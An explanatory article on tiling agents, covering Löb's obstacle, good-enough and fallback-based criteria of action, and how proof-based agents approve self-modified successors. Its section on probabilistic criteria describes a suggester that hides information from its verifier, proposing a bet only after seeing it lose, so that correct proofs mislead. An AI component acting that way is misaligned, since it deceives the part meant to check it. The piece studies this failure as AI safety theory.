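# Why agents that must prove an action optimal cannot approve successors like themselves, while agents that accept good-enough actions can

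## Agents that act only on proof, and how they judge successors

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among actions according to how it values their outcomes. Some agents can build another agent or rewrite their own program. Results then depend on choices that the first agent does not make. The theory of self-modifying agents is about how an agent could decide, before it hands over control, whether to trust its successor.

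Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff opened one branch of this theory in 2013 with *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent in this branch takes an action only once it has a mathematical proof that the action satisfies some fixed condition. If the condition is that the action is good enough, or no worse than a safe default, the agent can approve a successor of its own design, within limits that a theorem of logic imposes. The argument for approving such a successor fails if the agent requires the best action available.

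### Successors and tiling

A *successor* is an agent that another agent (its parent) builds or turns itself into, and that then acts on its own decisions. This covers both building a robot and editing one's own code, which older models of artificial agents treat as different kinds of act. In those models, the agent exchanges signals with an environment but stands outside it, much as Descartes placed the mind outside the physical world. One such model is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI assumes that its future versions will keep maximizing expected utility, so the question of whether to trust them doesn't arise.

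The alternative is to make the agent a part of the world it acts on. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) does this by adapting a framework from Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring. In this model, an action determines both what the agent does outwardly, such as moving a robot's arm, and what internal state the agent is in afterwards. "Move the arm and keep the present code" and "move the arm and install new code" are therefore two possible actions, and the agent judges them in the same way. An agent that keeps its code has also chosen a successor, one identical to itself, and it needs a reason to expect good results from that successor as much as from any other.

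A design *tiles* if agents of that design can approve successors of the same design, generation after generation, like floor tiles repeating a pattern. Approval requires trust, which LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* defines, in a deterministic logical setting, as having a formal proof that later agents' conclusions will be true.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had in mind an agent that builds a slightly better version of itself, which builds a slightly better version again, and so on. Even small risks accumulate over a long chain like this. If each rewrite independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving what mattered, the chance of preserving it through a thousand rewrites would be only about 37 per cent. They worked on this at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, where the practical concern was artificial intelligence that improves itself until it far surpasses its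 makers. In the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares single out one part of that concern, which is that the first agent must reason reliably about its future versions even if they are far more intelligent than it is.

### Criteria of action

Agents usually compare actions with uncertain results by their *expected utility*. Each possible outcome has a utility, a number that measures how much the agent values it. An action's expected utility is the sum of these utilities, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome given the action. Suppose an agent has to send medicine across a river, and a full delivery has utility 1 while a lost shipment has utility 0. A boat gets through with probability 0.9, so sending the boat has expected utility 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. A shipment by road is certain to arrive, but heat spoils part of the load, and the agent values what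 arrives at 0.8.

A *satisficer* accepts any action that reaches a set goal or a set level of expected utility. If the level is 0.75, it may send the boat or take the road, and nothing in its design favors either. A *maximizer* accepts only an action with the highest expected utility available, so it has to send the boat unless a third route is better.

When the agent acts only on proof, each of these policies becomes a *criterion of action*, a condition the agent must prove about an action before taking it. The table lists the four criteria that matter here, and EU(*a*) is the expected utility of action *a*.

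| Criterion | What the agent must prove about action *a* |
|---|---|
| Good enough | EU(*a*) is at least some set level, or *a* achieves a set goal |
| No worse than a fallback | EU(*a*) is at least the expected utility of a fixed default action |
| Better than staying the same | EU(*a*) is higher than the expected utility of keeping the present plan or program |
| Best available | EU(*a*) is at least EU(*b*), for every available action *b* |

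The rows run roughly from least to most demanding, though one could set the level in the first row so high that no action reaches it. The agent needs one fact about one action for the first row, but for the last it needs a fact about everything it could have done instead, including the routes across the river that it has never examined.

The agent can do all this without calculating expected utilities. Fallenstein and Soares give their agent a definition of the function EU in the language of set theory, but do not assume that it ever computes EU for a particular action. It is often possible to prove that one value is at least as large as another without knowing either. For example, if two boats are alike except that one carries a spare engine, and the engine can do no harm, one can prove that the boat with the spare is at least as good a choice without knowing either boat's chances of completing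 the trip.

Hardly anyone expects a real agent to act only on proof. Fallenstein and Soares grant in the 2014 paper that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they give two reasons for starting from it. It is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and a successor is source code before it runs. They also expect much of the analysis to have counterparts in frameworks without proofs. In the 2015 abstract they add the more modest defence that proof was the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. The second of the 2014 reasons is the most important and the least secure, because researchers dispute whether the difficulties remain when agents reason with probabilities instead of proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) treats agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion as the historical starting point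 of the field, and sketches tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility instead.

Programs that change themselves only on proof now exist, though on a small scale. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin 2026) describes a system of interpreters (programs that run other programs) in which a running program can change the rules by which the system runs it. Each change must come with a proof that it is a "conservative extension", one that adds to the system without altering what it already did. A small trusted checker verifies the proof before the change takes effect. The proposer may be a person, a search procedure or a large language model, and nobody has to trust it. In Amin's example, the checker accepts a new rule by which a number in the position of a function multiplies what follows it, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a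 change that would double every numerical result. This is a criterion of action in the sense above, and a tolerant one, since it does not require a proof that the change is the best possible.

### Provable and true

In logic, a *theory* is a formal system of axioms and rules of inference. Examples include Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, and ZFC set theory, in which nearly all of ordinary mathematics can take place. A proof in a theory T is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. Logicians write T ⊢ φ when the sentence φ has a proof in T. Proofs can be checked mechanically, which makes them an attractive basis for action, because an agent can accept a proof from any source, however doubtful, without added risk as long as the checker is sound.

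A sentence may be true without being provable. Gödel showed in 1931 how to construct a sentence of arithmetic that is equivalent to the claim that Peano arithmetic does not prove it. Peano arithmetic does not prove this sentence, so the sentence is true. A theory with a bad axiom may also prove false sentences, and an inconsistent theory proves every sentence. An agent that acts only on proof will therefore miss a safe action if it can't find a proof that the action is safe, and will take an unsafe action if it has a proof that the action is safe.

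Gödel's method also lets a theory express statements about its own proofs. It assigns a code number to every formula and every proof, so that "some number codes a proof of φ" becomes a statement about numbers, which arithmetic can express. This statement is written □φ and read "φ is provable". When several theories are under discussion, a subscript on the box shows which theory's proofs are meant. □φ is a sentence in T's own language, which T may or may not prove and which can occur inside longer sentences, whereas T ⊢ φ is a claim about T made from outside.

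One such longer sentence is □φ → φ, which means that if φ is provable, then φ is true. The *soundness schema* of a theory is the family of all sentences of this form, one for each formula φ. A theory of this kind cannot combine them into the single sentence "everything provable is true" because, by a theorem of Alfred Tarski, it cannot define truth for its own language.

### Löb's theorem

Everyone who relies on Peano arithmetic accepts its soundness schema, at least tacitly, and they are right to, since everything that Peano arithmetic proves about the natural numbers is true. One might expect Peano arithmetic to prove the schema as well. It does not, and the exact extent of the failure is surprising. Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about a sentence that is equivalent to its own provability, the mirror image of Gödel's sentence: is it provable or not? Martin Löb's answer three years later, as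 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, settled Henkin's question as a by-product of something more general. For any theory T that contains enough arithmetic, and any sentence φ:

> If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

So unless T proves φ, it cannot prove that a proof of φ would be trustworthy. Suppose φ is "the boat has expected utility at least 0.75". If T cannot prove φ, then it also cannot prove "if T proves that the boat has expected utility at least 0.75, then it does".

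If φ is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, the conditional becomes "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". This is equivalent to "T does not prove that 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this, T also proves that 0 = 1. So any theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Gödel had proved the special case long before Löb, by other means, and the general theorem follows from it by a short informal argument. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add "not φ" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T has no proof of φ, because such a proof would imply φ, which contradicts the new axiom. T has no proof of φ exactly when "not φ" can be added to it without contradiction, so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, only an inconsistent theory can do that. The enlarged theory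 is therefore inconsistent, so T proves φ.

An agent using T can rely on a proof in T that it has checked line by line. If the proof is of φ, the agent has then proved φ itself and doesn't need the soundness schema. It needs the schema when it knows, or supposes, that a proof exists but has not seen it. An agent deciding whether to build a successor is nearly always in that position.

### Successors that the parent cannot predict

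The reason goes back to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that when he tried to write about minds greater than human ones, he reached "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied" (quoted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*). The standard illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM program that played chess against Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they could study how it searched through possible continuations and conclude from this that it was trying to win and was good at it. As Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out, a person can become more confident about the result of the game while becoming less confident about the next move.

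The *Vingean principle* applies this to agents that build other agents. It requires an agent to approve a successor from general facts about its design, without predicting its particular actions. A parent that could foresee every move of its successor might gain an extra pair of hands or a presence in another place by building it, but it would gain no intelligence, because it would already have done all the successor's thinking. The principle also applies when an agent isn't building a new machine. GreaterWrong's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute, who has to judge whether the extra thought will help without knowing what the thought will be.

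One reader of Arbital's page correctly objects that a person with enough time could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program with pencil and paper, so the principle has to assume limited time. But a parent that works through its successor's whole program has in effect run the successor to decide whether to run it. This method fails if the successor is dangerous or needs more computing power than the parent has.

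Textbook models of rational choice violate the principle, as Fallenstein and Soares complain of expected utility maximization in the 2015 abstract. To find the expected utility of an action, an ideal maximizer works out all the consequences, including its own later choices. Proofs allow more abstract reasoning, because they can establish that every member of a class has some property without examining any member. The working rule in the theory of tiling agents is therefore that a successor's actions may appear only inside quantifiers. The parent may reason about "whatever action the successor takes", but not about the particular action it will take.

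It is now possible to see what a parent can learn and what it wants to learn. Let C be a criterion of action, and C(*a*) the sentence that action *a* meets it. By reading the successor's source code, the parent can establish that its motors respond only when a checker has accepted a proof. Leaving aside the case in which the successor finds no proof and falls back on some default, this gives:

> For every action *a*: if the successor takes *a*, then □C(*a*).

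What the parent would like to have is the same sentence without the box:

> For every action *a*: if the successor takes *a*, then C(*a*).

To infer that an action *a* is optimal from the successor's proof that it is, the parent needs the soundness schema of the successor's theory, in a form that covers an unspecified *a*. If parent and successor use the same consistent theory, Löb's theorem prevents the parent from proving this schema. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

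Suppose the parent can prove that every action its successor takes will meet the criterion, perhaps because the parent's theory proves the successor's theory sound. The parent must still prove that *building the successor* meets the criterion, since that is the action it is about to take. For some criteria this follows directly, but for others it does not, for reasons unrelated to Löb's theorem.

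Suppose an agent takes an action only if its theory T proves that the action meets a criterion C. It may then build a successor that also acts only on proof of C only if T proves that building the successor meets C. If *b* is the action of building that successor, the question is which criteria C allow T to prove C(*b*), written T ⊢ C(*b*).

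## Accepting any action proven good enough

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff begin with the most tolerant criterion. Their agent has a goal, G, which an outcome either achieves or fails to achieve, and it is indifferent among the outcomes that achieve it. There is also a null outcome, written ∅, which is the harmless result when an agent finds no acceptable action and does nothing. The agent takes an action only if it has a proof that the action leads to G or to ∅. If Do(*a*) stands for "the agent takes action *a*" and ∨ for "or", the criterion is:

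> C(*a*): Do(*a*) → (G ∨ ∅)

A parent with this criterion can approve a successor that has it too, and the argument is short.

### The approval step by step

Let *b* be the action of building the successor, T the parent's theory and S the successor's theory, and let □ₛφ mean that φ has a proof in S. Assume for now that T is stronger than S, meaning that T proves everything S proves and also proves the soundness schema of S. Adding that schema to S as axioms gives such a T. The assumption is substantial because, by Löb's theorem, a consistent theory cannot prove its own soundness schema.

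The parent then reasons as follows, with *a* ranging over everything the successor could do.

| Line | What T proves | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the parent does *b*, then for every *a*: Do(*a*) → □ₛC(*a*) | The successor's code |
| 2 | For every *a*: □ₛC(*a*) → C(*a*) | The soundness schema of S |
| 3 | If the parent does *b*, then for every *a*: Do(*a*) → (G ∨ ∅) | Lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | If the parent does *b* and the successor takes no action, then ∅ | The successor's code and the surroundings |
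| 5 | If the parent does *b*, then G ∨ ∅ | Lines 3 and 4 |

Line 5 is C(*b*), which is what the parent had to prove before it could build anything.

The parent learns line 1 by reading the successor's code, without having to understand how the successor looks for proofs.

Only line 2 of the argument needs the soundness schema. Fallenstein and Soares state it in the form this step requires. For every formula φ, the parent's theory proves the single sentence "for every number *n*, if φ(*n*) has a proof, then φ(*n*)", where numbers encode actions. Because "for every number" is part of the sentence, the parent can apply it to an action that it cannot name.

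Line 3 needs no extra safeguard against misleading proofs of C(*a*). A conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the successor could establish C(*a*) for a disastrous *a* by proving that it will never take *a*. But if it then acted on that proof, it would take *a*, and S would have proved something false. A sound theory proves nothing false, so the parent's trust in S already covers this case.

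### Two registers

A simple example uses a pair of registers, cells that each store a number. The agent receives $20 if the registers come to hold two numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12 (G). It receives nothing if they stay untouched (∅), and it loses $1,000 if they end up in any other state.

Guessing is a poor policy with these payoffs, because a guess that is right with probability *p* has an expected value of 20*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) dollars, which is positive only if *p* exceeds about 98 per cent. An agent that writes to the registers only when it has a proof doesn't need to make this calculation.

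Suppose the parent has not worked out the numbers and considers building a successor to do so. The parent checks that the successor can write to the registers only after a proof in S that the result will be G or ∅. It also checks that building the successor does not change the registers, because overwriting one during construction would make line 4 false. It can then conclude that building the successor will bring in $20 or nothing, and will not cost $1,000.

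Once built, the successor looks for two numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12. They are the solutions of *x*² − 8*x* + 12 = 0, which factors into (*x* − 2)(*x* − 6) = 0, so the numbers are 2 and 6. A proof that writing them achieves G has to show that 2 + 6 = 8, that 2 × 6 = 12, and that the write command does what it should. If the successor found 3 and 5 instead, the sum would be right but the product would be 15. No sound theory proves that writing these numbers achieves G, so the checker would block the command.

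The successor could just as well write 6 in the first register and 2 in the second. The parent did not know which order the successor would choose, and its approval did not depend on the order.

### Why the null outcome has to be allowed

The parent could not approve the successor if the criterion left out ∅ and required proof that an action achieves G. Line 3 would end in G alone, since all the successor's actions would achieve G. But line 4 would not change, because the successor does nothing if it finds no proof, and the result is ∅. The parent could still prove only that building the successor leads to G or ∅, which would not meet the stricter criterion.

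To rule out the second possibility, the parent would have to prove that the successor's search will succeed. It could do this for the registers, because a program that tries every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 8 is certain to reach 2 and 6. But suppose the goal is instead to write down two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is a given 600-digit number. Quick tests can show that such a number is composite without revealing any of its factors, so the parent could know that a solution exists and still have no proof that its successor will find one in the time available. The parent could get that proof by solving the problem itself, but then the successor would have nothing left to do.

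For the design to tile, every generation must accept "G or ∅", not just the parent. Suppose the parent accepts "G or ∅" while its successor insists on G. The parent can approve this successor, since whatever achieves G also achieves "G or ∅". But the successor cannot approve a successor of its own, for the reason just described, so the line of agents ends after one generation.

This tolerance allows many unwanted actions. A successor that generated random strings of symbols and submitted them to its checker would almost never find a proof and so almost never act, yet it would pass the parent's test as easily as a highly capable one. The parent could also meet its own criterion by leaving the registers alone. The proof rules out the loss of $1,000, but gaining the $20 depends on how well the successor searches, which the proof doesn't cover.

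Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe an agent with these two jobs divided between two parts. A *suggester* looks for promising actions and tries to prove that they meet the criterion. A *verifier* checks the proofs and approves an action only if its proof is correct. The suggester can be arbitrarily ingenious and opaque, because the parent has to trust only the verifier. The worst an incompetent or hostile suggester can do is fail to provide a proof, in which case the agent does nothing.

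This is reassuring only if doing nothing is harmless, which is an assumption about the world. Leaving registers untouched harms nobody, but if an agent has to send medicine across a river, doing nothing leaves patients without it. The derivation still goes through if that outcome is labeled ∅, because the agent's designer chooses what counts as ∅ and that choice is a premise of the derivation.

### How the guarantee passes down

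The argument works because the criterion depends only on an action's results. The only results of building the successor are the results of what the successor then does or fails to do. If all of those are acceptable, so is building the successor.

The same holds when the criterion is a level of utility instead of a goal. Suppose the level is 0.75, and the successor could prove that each of five routes across the river reaches it. The parent may not know which route the successor will take, but it can still conclude that if the successor sends the medicine, the expected utility will be at least 0.75, because that is true of all five routes. If the successor fails to find any of the five proofs, the result is ∅, which the parent had already accepted.

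One of the successor's actions might be to build an agent of its own. The parent needs no separate argument for this, because "for every *a*" in line 3 covers building an agent as well as writing to a register. The successor will build a third agent only if it has proved that doing so leads to G or ∅, and the parent trusts its proofs. The parent's single proof therefore covers every later generation. The successor must still find its own proof before it builds the third agent, and on the present assumption that requires a theory stronger than the third agent's.

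Proof appealed to Yudkowsky as a way to keep small risks from accumulating over a long chain of rewrites. In his June 2013 announcement of the paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, he denied that the aim was a feeling of absolute safety. If the axioms are true, a thousand proofs from them are no riskier than one, whereas each additional statistical test may add a risk of its own.

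Readers of the announcement questioned whether proof was the only way to achieve this. One pointed out that the risk at each step need not be zero if it shrinks fast enough. For example, chances of failure of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on add up to less than 2 per cent over an endless series of rewrites. Another reader asked what would make the risk shrink that fast, and no one in the thread gave a convincing answer.

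A graduate student in machine learning made a more developed proposal, based on the theory of martingales, which are quantities whose expected future value equals their present value. Benja Fallenstein illustrated it with a civilisation that controls a share *X* of the universe's resources, between 0 and 1, and can never recover if its share falls to 0. Suppose the civilisation follows a strategy that keeps its expected share at any later time at least as large as its present share. Since *X* is never more than 1, its expected value at a later time cannot exceed the probability that it is then above 0. The probability of surviving to any later time is therefore at least as large as the present share. A civilisation that controls 99 per cent of the resources has at least a 99 per cent chance of lasting forever, even though it takes some risk at every step.

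The mathematics is correct, and it shows that a guarantee can hold along an endless chain of successors without a proof at every step. Fallenstein's own reservation was that it mostly restates the desired result. One would still need a quantity that measures the soundness of a self-modifying agent as *X* measures a share of resources, and some reason to believe that the quantity's expected value never falls. Yudkowsky also asked where the basic statistical guarantees would come from, since test results from one context may not carry over to the next. A proof-based approach does have a source for its guarantees, at least on the narrow question of what a program will do when a computer runs it.

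### At least $20 on average

Few actions in the physical world have certain results, so Yudkowsky and Herreshoff next consider a version with probabilities. In this version, the agent takes an action only if it has proved that the action's expected utility is at least $20.

At first sight, the guarantee should pass down as before, by an argument that can be reconstructed as follows. Suppose the successor will make one of several observations before it acts, and has proved for each one that the action it will take has an expected utility of at least $20 given that observation. The expected utility of building the successor is the average of these expected utilities, weighted by the probability of each observation. Since each is at least $20, so is their average, and the parent can approve the successor.

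If the successor finds nothing worth doing after some of its observations, and this null outcome is worth less than $20, its expected utility may fall below $20. The parent can allow for this by requiring an expected utility of at least $20 only when the outcome is not null. This matches the older criterion, under which the agent either achieves something acceptable or leaves things as they were.

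The trouble comes from the suggester. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff imagine a bet that pays $50 if a fair coin lands heads and $10 if it lands tails. Its expected value is 0.5 × $50 + 0.5 × $10 = $30. An agent that knows only that the coin is fair can prove that the bet meets the agent's criterion.

Suppose the suggester has seen how the coin landed and the verifier has not. The suggester proposes the bet only when the coin has landed tails. With each proposal, it attaches a correct proof that a bet on a fair coin with these payoffs has an expected value of $30. The verifier finds no error, and the agent bets. In a hundred tosses, the agent would bet about fifty times and expect to collect about $1,500, but it would collect about $500 because each of those bets pays $10.

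A successor that bets only when it has proved an expected value of at least $20 can still make bets worth less than that on average, even if its theory is sound and its verifier works perfectly. A parent could therefore overestimate these bets while trusting the successor's proofs as fully as the derivation requires, so Löb's theorem plays no part in the error.

### Why further facts overturn probabilities and leave proofs standing

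Ordinary proof is *monotonic*, which means that if a sentence follows from some premises, it still follows when one adds more. The agent that has proved that writing 2 and 6 achieves G may learn any number of other truths, and none of them will undo the proof. It also does not matter who supplied the proof or why. If a hostile suggester offered a proof only when it hoped to do harm, the conclusion would still be true.

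This allows a parent to trust a successor that knows more than it does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider successors with sensors in a world that is deterministic but partly unknown, so the successor acts on readings its parent has never seen. The parent could check every possible combination of readings, but the number doubles with each on-off sensor, and thirty sensors give more than a billion. They instead look for a general argument that if the successor accepts only correct readings, then its extra premises are true, and so is whatever it proves from them.

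Expected utility, by contrast, depends on the information used to calculate it. The bet is worth $30 given a fair coin, but $10 given that the coin has landed tails. Both figures are correct, but the first is a good reason to accept the bet only for someone who doesn't know how the coin landed and isn't dealing with anyone who has used that information. In the coin example, the suggester proposes the bet only after tails, so the proposal is itself evidence. A verifier that knew the suggester's habits could therefore value the bet at $10 and refuse. But the agent was divided into a suggester and a verifier so that the verifier wouldn't need such knowledge, and the suggester is the part of a successor that its parent is least able to predict.

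A suggester that was badly made rather than malicious would cause a similar problem on a smaller scale if it happened to make proposals more often when some unmentioned fact was unfavorable. In the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky says that separating the verifier from the suggester fails for agents that use expected utility, because probabilistic reasoning is not monotonic. He considers it progress to be able to state the difficulty so exactly.

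### What Yudkowsky and Herreshoff assumed instead

One solution is to require the successor to observe every uncertain quantity in the problem before it chooses an action, so that the suggester cannot hide any of them. The parent may not know how the coin will land, but it knows that the successor will look. If the coin lands heads, the bet is worth $50 and the successor can accept it. If it lands tails, the bet is worth $10, so the suggester has no way to prove that it is worth $20 or more.

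With this assumption the parent can again approve the successor, but the assumption removes most of what makes probability useful, because people usually have to decide before they know the outcome. An agent that could act only after every relevant uncertainty was settled could not plant a crop or send a boat across a river.

The system also cannot represent a probability that changes. It leaves an unknown quantity without a value until the observation arrives. If it started with an axiom that set the quantity to 0.7, as a prior probability, and then added an axiom from its sensors that set it to 1, it could prove that 0.7 = 1. From that contradiction it could also prove that a ruinous action has an expected utility of at least $20, so the criterion would no longer exclude any action. In their abstract, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the construction "very crude" and describe the problem of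 finding a basic decision criterion for self-modifying agents that use probabilities as still open.

A year later, Fallenstein and Soares's model handled the coin more simply. Their suggester receives only the agent's observation and must supply a proof about expected utility *given that observation*. If the observation includes how the coin landed, the bet has the correct value in the proof, $50 or $10. If it doesn't, the suggester has no more information about the result than the verifier, unless someone has written the result into its code. The agent can act while the coin is in the air, and a later observation does not contradict an earlier one, because the bet's expected utilities before the toss and after tails are two values of one fixed function. Their criterion compares each proposed action with what a default policy would have done, rather than with a set level such as $20.

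## Accepting any action proven no worse than a fallback

Fallenstein and Soares give their agent a policy that it could follow in any case, and the agent compares every other action with that policy. The policy is its *fallback*, a fixed default that prescribes an action for each observation the agent might make. Let *f*(*o*) be the action that the fallback prescribes after observation *o*, and let EU(*o*, *a*) be the expected utility of action *a* given *o*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent takes an action *a* of its own devising only if it has a proof of this criterion:

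> C(*a*): EU(*o*, *a*) ≥ EU(*o*, *f*(*o*))

Otherwise it does what the fallback prescribes, whether the suggester crashed, made a mistake in the proof or found nothing to propose.

Anyone who trusts the agent's theory T can see that the agent does at least as well as its fallback, because it takes either the fallback action or an action that T proves to be at least as good. That argument was reason enough to build the agent, and Fallenstein and Soares want the agent to be able to use the same argument when it considers building a successor of the same kind.

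They connect the agent's two parts to a phrase from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who hoped for a machine that would be "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The fallback is meant to prevent destruction, and it can start as "do nothing", which is at least unlikely to destroy the world. Any benefit has to come from the suggester.

*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares 2014) calls agents of this kind "meliorizing", though the name better fits an agent that insists on a strict improvement. Soares describes the required proof as a proof of *more* expected utility, but the formula uses ≥, so an action that only equals the fallback also passes. These agents are also not maximizers, as a commenter on the LessWrong post *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* points out to its author, who had treated the two as the same.

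### A handover worth at least 0.53

This example returns to the agent that has to send medicine across a river, with new, invented figures. Its fallback is to send a porter over a footbridge, which has an expected utility of 0.50. It could instead hand the job to a successor that will read a water gauge before deciding what to do. The gauge will show low water with probability 0.6 and high water with probability 0.3. With the remaining probability of 0.1, the successor breaks down and the outcome is worth 0.2. The successor's own fallback is to send the ferry, which is worth 0.6 in low water and 0.5 in high water.

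The handover is worth the average of what follows from it, weighted by probability. The parent can't calculate this average, because it doesn't know what the successor will do after reading the gauge. But it can calculate what the average would be if the successor always sent the ferry:

> 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.36 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.53

If the parent can also prove that the successor never does worse than its own fallback, then the handover is worth at least 0.53. That is more than 0.50, so the parent may go ahead.

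Suppose the gauge then shows low water, and the successor finds a boatman who knows the channel. Sending the medicine with him is worth 0.9. If the successor would always make this discovery in low water, the handover was worth more than the parent had proved:

| What happens after the handover | Probability | Value if the successor sends the ferry | Value with the boatman in low water |
|---|---|---|---|
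| Low water | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| High water | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Breakdown | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Weighted average | | 0.53 | 0.71 |

The parent relied on the ferry, which it knew enough about, and on a general fact about how the successor chooses, so it did not need to foresee the boatman or the figure of 0.71.

If the ferry were worth only 0.3 in high water, the guaranteed average would drop to 0.47 and the parent's argument for approving the successor would fail, even though a successor that found the boatman would bring the true value to 0.65. A parent of this kind ignores any talent in a successor that the parent can't prove, so it cannot approve a brilliant successor with a poor fallback.

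Keeping the porter as the successor's fallback wouldn't help either. If the porter is worth 0.50 at any water level, the guaranteed average is 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.02 = 0.47, which is below 0.50 because nothing offsets the risk of a breakdown. The ferry offsets that risk by being better than the porter in low water. With low water still twice as likely as high, the ferry could offset a breakdown chance of up to about 18 per cent.

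### The three conditions

The general argument has the same form. Let *b* be the action of installing the successor, *d*(*o′*) the action that the successor takes after its observation *o′*, and *f′*(*o′*) the action that its fallback prescribes. P(*o′*) is the probability of that observation, P(∗) is the probability of a breakdown, and *u* is the expected utility if one occurs. EU′ measures expected utility from the successor's position. The parent needs a proof in T of each of these conditions:

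| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| The handover is worth the average of what the successor obtains | EU(*o*, *b*) = P(∗) × *u* + Σ P(*o′*) × EU′(*o′*, *d*(*o′*)) |
| The new fallback, if always followed, is at least as good as the present one | P(∗) × *u* + Σ P(*o′*) × EU′(*o′*, *f′*(*o′*)) ≥ EU(*o*, *f*(*o*)) |
| The successor never does worse than its own fallback | For every *o′*: EU′(*o′*, *d*(*o′*)) ≥ EU′(*o′*, *f′*(*o′*)) |

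Σ denotes a sum over all the observations the successor might make. In the sum that gives the value of the handover, replacing each of the successor's actions with the one its fallback prescribes cannot raise any term, because the successor never does worse than its fallback. The resulting sum is the value of always following the new fallback, which is at least the value of the present fallback. So EU(*o*, *b*) ≥ EU(*o*, *f*(*o*)), which is C(*b*), the sentence the parent had to prove.

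The criterion compares the fallbacks' average values, so the new fallback may be worse in some circumstances. If the ferry were worth 0.4 in high water, the average would still be exactly 0.50, and the parent could approve the successor because the criterion allows equality.

In the causal-graph version of the proof, Soares at first requires the parent to prove that the handover will work with probability 1. This is unrealistic for a physical machine, because a cosmic ray, an unexpected failure or another agent may interfere. Soares then drops the requirement and accounts for the chance of failure in the comparison of fallbacks, as the breakdown term does here.

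### Where the parent has to trust the successor's theory

To prove the value of the handover and how the fallbacks compare, the parent needs facts about the world: how installation works, how often the river is high and how reliable the ferry is. It doesn't need to judge the successor's reasoning.

It does need one to prove that the successor never does worse than its own fallback. Let S again be the successor's theory. By reading the successor's code, the parent can prove the following:

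> For every *o′*: either *d*(*o′*) = *f′*(*o′*), or □ₛ(EU′(*o′*, *d*(*o′*)) ≥ EU′(*o′*, *f′*(*o′*)))

The successor either follows its fallback or has a proof in S that its action is at least as good. If it follows its fallback, the inequality holds because both sides are equal. If it has a proof, the parent needs the soundness schema of S, as it did with the registers. Each number in the schema now codes a pair of an observation and an action, which is possible because Fallenstein and Soares's agent has finitely many of each. It is a separate question which theories allow the parent to take this step, and the same question arises for agents that accept any good-enough action.

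The criterion for the registers needed an exception for the null outcome. An agent with a fallback doesn't, because following the fallback has an expected utility like any other course of action, and the parent has already counted it.

The successor must also share its parent's values. The proofs in S are useful to the parent only if they are about EU′, the function used in the value of the handover. A successor that instead proved that its actions would keep at least as many boats afloat could be right every time and still leave the medicine to rot on the bank. Soares therefore lists the same utility function among the properties that the parent must establish, along with a sound theory and a fallback at least as good as the parent's. The successor's program can otherwise differ from the parent's in every detail, provided that the parent can prove the either-or sentence about it.

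### A bar that moves with circumstances

An agent with a fixed level of utility needs someone to pick the level, and a level that suits one situation may not suit another. If the river agent's level were 0.75, it would do nothing in high water, because the best action it knows is the ferry, at 0.5. With a level of 0.40 it could act in high water, but in low water it might choose an action worth 0.41 when the ferry is worth 0.6. The fallback sets the level at 0.6 in low water and 0.5 in high water, and nobody has to choose these numbers in advance or even know them, as with the two boats that differ only in a spare engine.

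A chance of breakdown also causes more trouble for an agent with a fixed level than for one with a fallback. (Neither of the 2014 papers makes this comparison, which is reconstructed from the same averages.) Suppose parent and successor both have a level of 0.40, and the successor breaks down with probability 0.1, an outcome worth 0.2. Then the parent can count on only 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.38, which is below its own level. To approve the successor, it would have to exempt breakdowns from its criterion or give the successor a higher level than its own. The fallback agent can keep its criterion unchanged, as long as the new fallback is good enough to make up the loss.

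Handovers can't go on forever if each is equally risky. Ten handovers in a row, each with a 10 per cent chance of a breakdown worth 0.2, have an expected utility of at most 0.48, even if the last agent achieves the maximum of 1. An agent using a sound theory could not prove such a plan at least as good as a fallback worth 0.50. The criterion therefore accounts for small risks that add up over generations, provided the agent's probabilities are right.

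The bar can also rise. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, suggest that one thing safety might mean for such an agent is that it can "ratchet up a minimum utility requirement". In the river example, once the successor has found the boatman in low water, it could install a third agent whose fallback is to send the medicine with him. If that handover carried no risk and the boatman stayed available, the third agent would start with a bar of 0.9, up from its predecessor's 0.6. But the criterion doesn't require this. The successor could also install an agent that falls back on the ferry, which would leave the bar at 0.6.

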